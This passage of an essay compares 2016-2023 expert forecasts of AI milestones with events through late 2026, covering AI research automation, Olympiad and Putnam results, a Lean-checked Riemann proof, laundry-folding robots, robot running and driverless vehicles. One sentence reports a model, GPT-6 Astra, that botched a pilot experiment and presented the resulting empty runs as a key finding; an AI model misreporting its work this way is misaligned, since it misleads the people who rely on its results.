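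The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

Even specialists who follow these measurements have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, one model had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the horizon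 for 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

These figures apply to work whose results a computer can check. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

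### The occupation of AI researcher

An AI researcher has to do all of these things, and respondents in both 2016 and 2023 expected the occupation to be the last of the survey's four to be automated, after surgeon. In 2016 the median forecast was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America.

Those dates conflict with the respondents' other answers. In the same survey, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years. Such intelligence could do every task, including an AI researcher's, so that occupation cannot be automated later. Among respondents who had studied in Asia, the gap is about 79 years. The 2023 respondents likewise expected machines to do every task by 2047 but expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later. The organisers found a similar gap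 between "all tasks" and "all occupations" in every round and could not explain it. People apparently think of a job as more than a list of tasks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides the best evidence that a job involves more than its individual tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its staff's regular work, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October, the best models met 65% of the criteria. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment but allowed the models under test too little text to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of runs returned nothing, which it presented as a key finding about those models.

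A competent researcher would normally catch that mistake, which would have ruined the study even if the code ran well. In November a follow-up by Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

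The remaining gap is slightly smaller than Epoch's tests suggest. The group had dropped a chart-making task because a model could already do it, so "none on any task" excludes work Epoch has already handed over to models. Epoch's staff also mostly collect and analyse data, whereas many researchers at AI companies spend most of their time on code and experiments, which models handle better.

Evidence from inside Anthropic is more dramatic but harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the researchers who saw it were very unsure how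 to interpret it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines largely because of that report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. This definition is close to the survey's idea of automating the occupation, but it leaves out cost.

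Their date rests on several methods. A linear extrapolation of the recent improvement in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to try, gives the second half of 2027. Another extrapolation, based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028. Both assume that models' judgement, which METR and Epoch found to be their weakest ability, will keep improving steadily. The group also admitted that it had been very surprised, since less than three months earlier, even under its most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4%.

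Other forecasts give later dates. METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that spring thought AI would probably become able to outperform strong professionals in every office job, but not until around 2050.

Neither AI researchers nor surgeons are fully automatable yet, so the predicted order is still untested. But AI already does a large share of the work at AI companies. AI research is much more likely to become automatable in the next few years than in the 22nd century, when the 2016 respondents from Asia and North America expected it.

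### Experts on their own work

The obvious explanation for such late dates is that people overestimate how hard their own job is. They know its exceptions and awkward cases, but they know other jobs mostly from outside. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within 50 years, but 80% of workers expected their own job to survive in its current form.

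The milestones support only part of this explanation. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write simple Python first and to fine-tune a model near the middle of the list, before it could fold laundry, although both tasks are ordinary work for an AI researcher. They put original research last, and expected publishable theorems even later than papers in their own field, machine learning. They seem to have overestimated the difficulty of research in general rather than of all their own work. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents skipped the "AI researcher" question most often, though nine in ten still answered it, so some may have found it unusually hard or unwelcome.

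Another of their answers makes it hard to defend ranking AI researchers last. The 2023 survey included an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct. If so, automated AI researchers would speed up work on every other kind of automation, including robot surgeons. A respondent who takes this seriously has a reason to put AI researchers before surgeons, or at least close to them.

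The researchers may still have been right about which parts of their work are hardest. The failures at Epoch and METR came in choosing a worthwhile question and in noticing that a result was an error, and a researcher in 2016 might well have named both. They were more likely wrong to assume that machines would need most of a century to learn these skills. No one has surveyed surgeons or truck drivers on the same question, so it is unclear whether people outside the field also expect AI research to be the last of the four jobs to be automated.

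## Competition mathematics and new theorems

The last two milestones in the 2016 order are mathematical: the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and routinely proving publishable theorems. The 2023 survey added the task of solving a long-standing open problem, which respondents expected even later than high-level machine intelligence.

| Milestone | Place in the predicted order | Median forecast | Position in December 2026 |
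|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 31st of 32 in 2016 | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely proving publishable theorems | 32nd of 32 in 2016 | 2059 | Not met as worded; 2026 if people may choose the problems |
| Solving a long-standing open problem | 39th of 39 in 2023 | After 2047 | 2026 if a mathematician may guide the work; strict date uncertain |

It can be consistent to expect machines to do every task better than people before they solve one famous problem, because people rarely solve such problems themselves. The survey's main example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2023, so a machine slightly better than the best mathematicians might still have needed years to solve another.

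### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. None of the milestones is about the Olympiad, but its problems resemble the Putnam's, and AI labs made it their main public test.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five students solved. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. But the programs had advantages that no student gets. People translated the problems into a formal language for them, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while students have four and a half hours each day for three problems. The result was still a surprise. Grace and colleagues point out that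 only three months earlier the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, had listed competition mathematics among the things machines did worse than people.

A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Their systems were language models that read the problems in English and wrote proofs in English within the students' time limit. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The olympiad's markers graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its model's.

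In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored full marks on that year's olympiad, according to AFP (July 2026). Seven of the 666 students earned perfect scores, according to NDTV (July 2026).

### The Putnam

Students have six hours to solve the Putnam's 12 problems, which are worth ten points each. The problems can draw on university subjects such as linear algebra, and markers give few points for anything less than a full proof, so the median score is usually close to zero. In 2024 the best of about 4,000 students scored 90 out of 120.

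In the same year, researchers released PutnamBench, a collection of several hundred old Putnam problems written in formal language. The programs they tried could prove only a handful. By the summer of 2025, a program from the Chinese company ByteDance had proved about half of the problems. This result is hard to compare with a contest score because the program had far more time than a student and the collection covers decades of exams.

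In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported what seems to be the first score at the level of the top entrants. Its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 on the 2024 exam, 28 points more than the best student. The solutions had been on the web for almost a year by then, so the model may have seen them in training.

Results on the next exam largely removed that doubt. The start-up Axiom ran its AxiomProver program on the new problems on 6 December 2025, the day students sat the exam. The program had proved eight of the 12 by about the end of the exam and nine by the next day, which would be worth 90 points. It later proved the other three. A newer ByteDance program solved 11 within nine hours. Students have less time, but the milestone sets no time limit and requires only a performance as good as that of "the best human entrants".

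Machines met the Putnam milestone in 2025, about 24 years before the median date given by researchers in 2016. The 2023 respondents were much closer. They expected it within ten years, and it took two. The 2016 researchers expected this milestone second to last, but it came before those for Angry Birds, StarCraft, telephone banking and a top-40 song.

### Learning from checkable answers

A language model that has only learned to imitate text can write something that looks like a proof but has a gap in it. From 2024, labs made models much better at mathematics by letting them write out long reasoning before answering, and by rewarding correct answers during training. In this reasoning, which can run to many thousands of words, a model can try an approach, reach a contradiction and start again.

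The training method is called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is known. A program checks each final answer, and the lab then adjusts the model to make the working in the successful attempts more likely and the working in the failed ones less likely. After a huge number of problems, useful habits such as trying small cases first become common, even if nobody has written examples for the model to copy. The human rankings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT are slower and more expensive to collect than these automatic checks, and a person may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

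Comparing final answers can't detect when a model reaches the right number by bad reasoning. It also does not work for problems that begin "prove that", which have no final answer. For these, many labs use a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

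Suppose a program has to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's standard library defines an even number as one that equals some whole number added to itself. The program may therefore assume that a = m + m and b = n + n, and it has to provide a number that gives a + b when added to itself. Lean accepts m + n because it can confirm from the rules of arithmetic that (m + n) + (m + n) equals a + b. It rejects an incorrect answer such as m × n, however persuasive the rest of the proof is.

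To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. When it got stuck on an olympiad problem, it practised on many variations of that problem, which is partly why it needed days.

As an alternative to formal proof, DeepSeek trained a second model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and used those grades as the training signal. This avoids translating anything into Lean, but the grader can accept a wrong proof if it is clever enough.

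### The olympiad forecasts of 2022

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) when an AI would win olympiad gold. The median expert predicted 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. The experts gave about a 9% chance of a gold by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters gave about 2%.

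A single event is weak evidence of which group forecasts better. If the experts gave it four times the probability the superforecasters did, it is evidence of about four to one in the experts' favour, which luck could easily explain. But the tournament had three other questions on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters did worse across all four. On average they gave about 9% to what happened, against about 25% for the experts.

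Two well-known writers on AI risk had already published differing forecasts on the same question in February 2022. Paul Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, gave a gold medal by 2025 about an 8% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely, gave it at least 16%.

The superforecasters expected AI to win gold in a school mathematics contest in 2035. A year later, survey respondents gave an earlier date for the Putnam. The superforecasters' late date shows that the belief that mathematics would be late extended beyond AI researchers. It doesn't show that the survey respondents were better judges, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts.

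### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a nineteenth-century formula estimates how many there are below any limit. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a related function, the zeta function, equals zero. If he was right, the formula's error can never grow much faster than the square root of the limit. His conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, became the most famous open problem in mathematics and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

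Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they did so in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof builds on an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a simpler version of the problem. To limit the number of solutions an equation can have, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 3)⁵ does at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as five zeros, there can be at most 200 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so they could not simply apply the argument to the primes.

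Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the corresponding full version. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a long chain serves the same purpose as one repeated zero. Claude proposed the length of the chain, the square root of the limit up to which one counts primes. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

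According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released only the Lean code, which has about 17 million lines, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Lean's users checked the code within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists their checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis because it was part of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted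 the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

The same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo. The proof was not written in Lean, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres.

Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as late as July and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz thinks the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, because many forecasters seldom update their numbers, but still much later than 2026. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%.

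### Without more input from humans

In the survey's version of the task, a machine receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and has to solve one "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis belongs on any such list, but Alpöge did far more than hand over the list. He supplied the plan and chose the setting in which it could work. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated, expert-guided work.

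It is hard to judge from outside how much that guidance mattered. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, considers Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage does not know how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both. If skill was essential, the same model would have failed for most other users, and the proof does not meet the milestone. If Claude would have found the same route with a vaguer prompt and more computing time, the milestone may already be feasible. Alpöge's account supports the view that his plan mattered early and that Claude did most of the work after that.

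Like the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem is a Millennium Prize Problem that was solved in 2026. The problem is whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down, for example by producing an infinite speed from a smooth start. OpenAI released a solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the day of the Riemann announcement, according to Williams. The September solution fully meets the milestone if OpenAI's staff did little more than state the problem. If they steered the work as Alpöge did, the milestone has not been fully met, because it requires a machine to work alone. Under the looser reading, the milestone was met in 2026 in either case.

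One objection is that machines may solve the famous problems that happen to suit them, which would be weak evidence that they can solve the rest. The milestone permits this, since it requires only one problem from a list. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis than for earlier results, because people had singled out that problem for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

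### Routinely, and with theorems of its own

The 2016 milestone for theorems requires a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that the top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". The quoted conditions make the milestone difficult, even though no theorem has to be as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem.

Before 2026, AI systems had found some new results, but usually with substantial human help or on questions that few people had tried. In January 2026, a language model from OpenAI and a theorem-proving program from the start-up Harmonic together settled one of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with very little human help. The problem was obscure, though, and one success doesn't show that AI systems can do this routinely.

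OpenAI's release of October 2026 is much stronger evidence. Torres reports that it contained 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. A single prompt leaves little room for human guidance, so these results come close to being produced "autonomously", and there are enough of them to come close to "routinely". Not all of them would interest a top journal, but the *Annals of Mathematics*, probably the most prestigious, publishes only a few dozen papers a year. If even a tenth of the results met its standard, they would fill most of a year's issues.

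A journal might not print these proofs as they stand. The researchers in 2016 meant theorems publishable "today", when journals expected a proof that a referee could read. A proof that exists only as millions of lines of Lean would not have met that standard, however important the theorem. Language models can also write papers, so this is a modest obstacle for most results, but it is a serious one for the Riemann proof, which people may need years to understand.

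The clause about generating theorems is the hardest to satisfy, because part of a mathematician's job is to find a statement that is true, provable and worth proving. A person who asks a model to settle a known question has already done that part. The best example of a machine doing it came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported a new theorem about the zeta function. An employee had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a different result along the way, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the work and related it to earlier research.

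Nobody had asked for that theorem, so the AI came up with the statement as well as the proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it the first major advance by AI on the distribution of primes, but said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The hypothesis was solved about three months later.

The work was not fully autonomous, however. Claude is the paper's sole author (Claude 2026), but a first-page note credits Jarred Sumner with posing the original problem and guiding the investigation. Sumner is a programmer, so he probably supplied little of the number theory, but even a non-specialist can help by telling a model which leads to follow.

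One unplanned theorem does not show that machines can regularly choose good theorems for themselves, and the 377 results do not settle the question. Epoch and METR found that models were still poor at choosing research questions in late 2026, though neither tested them on pure mathematics. Read strictly, the milestone therefore remains unmet. If a person may supply the problem, machines met it in 2026, about 33 years before the median date.

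The strict reading changes the order less than one might expect. Even if the theorem milestone is still unmet, so is laundry, which the researchers had put third. On the looser reading, theorems also came before the bestselling novel, although respondents had expected the novel much sooner.

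## Laundry, Lego, running, driving and surgery

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry like a shop employee by early 2022, and to outrun the fastest people over 5 km by 2028. Robots reached the required running speed in 2026, but they still fold laundry too slowly. Laundry, running and Lego were the only physical tasks on the original list, and in 2023 the organisers added wiring a new house. Three of the surveys' four occupations (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon) also involve physical work.

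| Milestone or occupation | Place in the predicted order | Median forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 3rd of 31 in 2016 | 2022 | Not met |
| Assemble any Lego set | 12th of 31 in 2016 | 2024 | Not met |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 24th of 31 in 2016 | 2028 | Met in 2026, going by half-marathon pace |
| Wire a new house | 36th of 39 in 2023 | After 2033 | Not met |
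| Truck driver | 1st of 4 occupations in 2016 | 2027 | Not fully automatable |
| Retail salesperson | 2nd of 4 occupations in 2016 | 2031 | Not fully automatable |
| Surgeon | 3rd of 4 occupations in 2016 | 2053 | Not fully automatable |

### Folding at a shop employee's speed

Grace and colleagues define the laundry milestone as folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Alexander's table shortens this to folding as well as the best humans, which raises the standard of neatness and leaves out speed. Speed has turned out to be the harder requirement. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded 50 towels without a failure, but it took almost 25 minutes for each.

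Robots are now closest to human speed at folding towels. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an 18-hour shift by a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics in an industrial laundry. The company reported a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's throughput. At that rate, the robot folds more towels in 18 hours than a person does in a normal working day, but the milestone is about speed.

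The American company Dyna Robotics has the longest commercial record. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in 2026. heise online reports that Dyna's machines run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries. In an earlier test, a Dyna robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 100 seconds, supposedly at 60% of human speed. At that ratio a person would take about a minute per napkin, which is slow unless the fold was elaborate.

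Clothing-shop employees mostly fold shirts, jumpers and trousers, which are harder to fold than towels. Dyna's newer model folds about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. An experienced employee probably needs well under half a minute per shirt, although nobody seems to have timed the median employee. Epoch AI rates basic laundry as "validated in lab", but its version of the task lets the robot take ten times as long as a person.

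The most detailed results for folding clothes come from Sunday, an American start-up whose wheeled robot, Memo, works beside a bed. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports 785 attempts in rooms the robot had never seen, with garments from size XXS to 8XL. Memo folded and stacked 99.1% of the garments without help. The median time per garment was 2 minutes 13 seconds, including picking it out of the pile. Shorts were quickest, at a median of 74 seconds. Sunday left out socks and underwear, which people usually pair or sort.

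The folds were fairly neat but perhaps not up to a shop's standard. About 74% of them got five stars out of five. Sunday's graders took off a star if matching edges were more than two inches apart, so a shirt with edges an inch and a half out of line could still get all five.

Sunday lent Memo robots to 20 households from its waiting list in the autumn. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that the robots handled 1,860 garments over several weeks and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. At the folding speed measured in July, that would be about 70 hours of work, with people controlling the robots for less than ten minutes. Other home robots rely on people much more. DeGeurin notes that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls Neo, a humanoid, for some chores.

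The laundry milestone remains unmet even though companies have worked on it, whereas Angry Birds may be unmet because of neglect. Companies were promoting folding machines before the survey's predicted date had passed. 凤凰网's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) reports that the maker of the $16,000 Laundroid filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and that a rival called FoldiMate never reached customers. The start-ups now working on folding have raised billions of dollars between them. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that one of them, Weave Robotics, opened orders in July for a $7,999 home robot.

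### Why cloth is hard

Six numbers fully describe a brick's position and orientation, three for each. No short list of numbers describes a crumpled shirt, because it can lie in practically endless ways, its folds hide parts of it, and it changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) gives the example of a T-shirt picked up by one corner, which makes the rest of it move. People shake the shirt out and feel for the sleeve, whereas a robot has to find the sleeve in a camera image, and many robots have little or no sense of touch.

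Robots have come closer to matching people at warehouse work, where objects mostly keep their shape, than at folding shirts. In a ten-hour contest, a humanoid from the company Figure sorted a parcel every 2.83 seconds and a human intern sorted one every 2.79 seconds, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. An intern may well be slower than an experienced sorter, though.

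Practice in simulation is also less useful for cloth. A simulator has to calculate how thousands of points on the fabric stretch, bend and rub against one another. A small error in the friction between two layers can put a sleeve in the wrong place, so the robot learns movements that suit the simulated shirt rather than a real one.

Simulation can still help. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an entry in a garment-folding competition for two-armed robots. The entry came first of 62 teams in the simulated round and second in the final with real clothes. To move to real cloth, Larchenko matched the real cameras to the simulated ones, varied the training images heavily and collected corrections from a person watching the real robot, but did not test which of these steps were necessary.

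Most training data for folding therefore has to be collected in the real world, in real time. The web has plenty of text and speech but almost no recordings of the forces and joint movements a robot needs. Whisper learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, while *DeMaVLA* (2026), a robot model for soft objects, had 37 hours of folding data, about 22 of them on shirts. It also had broader training on other robot data.

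Reliability is a further problem, because a robot must handle many garments to finish a load. Loads in Sunday's home trial averaged about 15 garments. If a robot succeeds with 95% of garments and its failures are independent, it will finish a load of 15 without a failure only 46% of the time. With a success rate of 99.1%, it will do so 87% of the time. Epoch AI reports that the company Physical Intelligence reached 95% on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% on harder items such as jeans.

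### Learning from demonstrations

Until the late 2010s, engineers usually programmed robots to fold laundry in a series of steps, such as finding a corner, gripping it, lifting it and finding the next corner. Each step needed its own rules, and the robot stopped when a garment did not fit them.

Most current systems learn from examples instead. A person controls the robot's arms through a fold while the system records the camera images and the position of every joint. Engineers then train a neural network on many such recordings to predict the person's next movements from the images and a short written instruction. The network usually starts as a model trained on pictures and text from the web, so it has some information about what a sleeve looks like before it is trained on folding. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model.

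Such a model needs a minimum number of demonstrations to work at all. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four models at folding shorts. With 100 demonstrations, all four failed all 50 of their trials. With 200, one model succeeded 52% of the time and the other three still failed every time.

Small errors tend to compound when a robot learns by imitation. If its grip is slightly off, the cloth ends up in a state the demonstrators never produced, so the network has no example to follow and its next movement is likely to be worse. One remedy is to have a person take over when the robot goes wrong and add the correction to the training data.

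Another approach is to let the robot learn from its own attempts. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained a second network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing its task. Movements that brought it closer than expected got a "good" label, and the robot's model learned to produce movements with that label. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number the robot completed per hour and roughly halved the failures.

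A robot also has to cope with homes it has never seen, and Sunday's results are the most informative on this. The company gave several versions of its model the same final training in its own rooms but different amounts of earlier training on recordings of human movements. With no earlier training, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. Training on an eighth of the recordings raised the success rate in unfamiliar conditions to 90%, and training on all of them raised it to 100%. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, which the company graded itself, but a rise from 14% to 90% is far too large to be luck.

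Broad training followed by a little specific training also produced ChatGPT. Robot makers adopted this method later because they first had to record the data. This suggests folding could now improve quickly. A lab with enough money could perhaps meet the milestone within a year or two, but in late 2026 the published speeds for folding clothes are still several times too slow.

### Lego sets and house wiring

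The Lego milestone looks further off than laundry, even though Lego bricks are rigid and don't pose the problems that cloth does. The machine must assemble "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", using robot hardware that wasn't designed for the task.

Nobody seems to have shown a general-purpose robot opening a boxed Lego set and following the booklet to the end. The robots that come closest build small models. In 2025 the start-up Generalist AI showed two ordinary robot arms copying small stacks of bricks that a person had just built. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have used pairs of arms to build larger designs, but with gripping tools made specially for Lego, which the milestone rules out.

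The number of pieces is a large part of the difficulty. A robot that places each piece correctly 99% of the time, and can't notice and repair its mistakes, will finish fewer than one in a hundred 500-piece sets. At 99.9%, it will finish about three in five. Sets also include axles, hinges, stickers and parts a few millimetres across, and pressing a new piece into place can dislodge one already placed.

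Epoch AI found robots just as far behind at assembling furniture. In the best demonstration with an IKEA shelf, a robot held the planks in place while a person put in all the screws. Robots do better at single insertions in easy conditions. One system plugged in four types of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each.

In 2016 the most advanced work the survey could cite was a robot that joined single large Lego pieces. Respondents who expected robots to assemble whole sets within a decade may have thought mainly about how simple the bricks are, and too little about the requirement that a robot be able to assemble any set.

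House wiring combines the difficulties of both tasks, because an electrician threads flexible cable through narrow spaces and then fixes it precisely to terminals. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. Those robots work at a fixed station on identical packs, whereas a building site changes daily. Robots on building sites mostly do single jobs. For example, the toolmaker Hilti sells one that drills holes in ceilings at the points marked in a digital plan. No robot has publicly wired a house, which is consistent with the 2023 respondents placing this milestone near the end of the order.

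### Faster than the fastest runners

The running milestone requires a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. This still looked distant in April 2025, when the winner of the first half-marathon for humanoid robots, held on roads in Beijing, took 2 hours 40 minutes. A person ran ahead of the robot with a transmitter for it to follow, helpers changed its batteries three times, and it fell once.

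A year later the winning time was 50 minutes 26 seconds. The phone maker Honor built the winning robot, which had long legs and liquid-cooled motors and found its own way round the course. Another Honor robot finished about two minutes sooner but received a penalty because a person steered it by remote control. The human record for the half-marathon is about 57 minutes.

At the winner's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, while the best human time for 5 km on a road is about 12 minutes 49 seconds. This comparison favours the humans, since runners go faster over 5 km than over 21 km. A robot also ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026, The Conversation reports, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

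The milestone can fairly be dated to 2026, almost two years before the median forecast, because the robot ran four times the required distance at more than the necessary speed. A very strict judge could still object that no elite runner has raced a robot over 5 km. The robots also had their own lane, and staff could help any that fell, but the milestone doesn't exclude either. The 2022 respondents who named a year gave 2032, according to Alexander's table, which was further off than the earlier forecast.

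Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people use without thinking are often hard for machines. Running and folding are both such skills, so the paradox does not explain why only running came early. Simulation explains more of the difference. A simulated runner consists of a few dozen rigid parts joined by motors, and normally only its feet touch anything, so a computer can run thousands of copies at once, with slightly different weights, motors and ground in each. The program gets years of practice in a few days, and what it learns then works fairly well on the real machine.

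The task is also easier to define. A runner has to stay upright and follow the road, and it seldom matters if a foot lands several centimetres off. A robot handling laundry would miss the edge of a sleeve with an error that size.

### Trucks and cars

Epoch AI gives much the same explanation for why navigation is generally ahead of object handling. A vehicle has no delicate contact forces to manage, and it can be 10 cm off its line without harm. The difficulty in driving is that a rare mistake can kill someone, whereas a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again.

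Driverless taxis are already a large business. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives more than half a million rides a week in American cities, according to Fortune (November 2026). Waymo analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company did the analysis itself, but the mileage is large enough that chance explains little of the gap.

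According to the same report, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. According to Carscoops (November 2026), Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

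Freeways have no pedestrians or junctions, which makes them seem easier than city streets, but cars move fast on them, and a closure can replace the usual lane markings with cones and hand signals. These difficulties matter more for trucks than for taxis, since long-distance trucks do most of their driving on freeways. Trucks also take longer to stop, so their sensors have to detect hazards from further away.

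In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, although Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety. Driverless highway trucking was therefore feasible, on at least one route, two years before the median forecast for truck drivers.

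The survey asked about the whole occupation, however. Truck drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, deal with warehouse staff and put out warning triangles after a breakdown. An unaided machine would have to do all this more cheaply than a person, or companies would have to reorganise the work so that somebody else does it. The forecast of 2027 could still be right, but only with rapid progress, including on the physical jobs outside the cab. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in both 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in the first round for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons.

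### Shops and operating theatres

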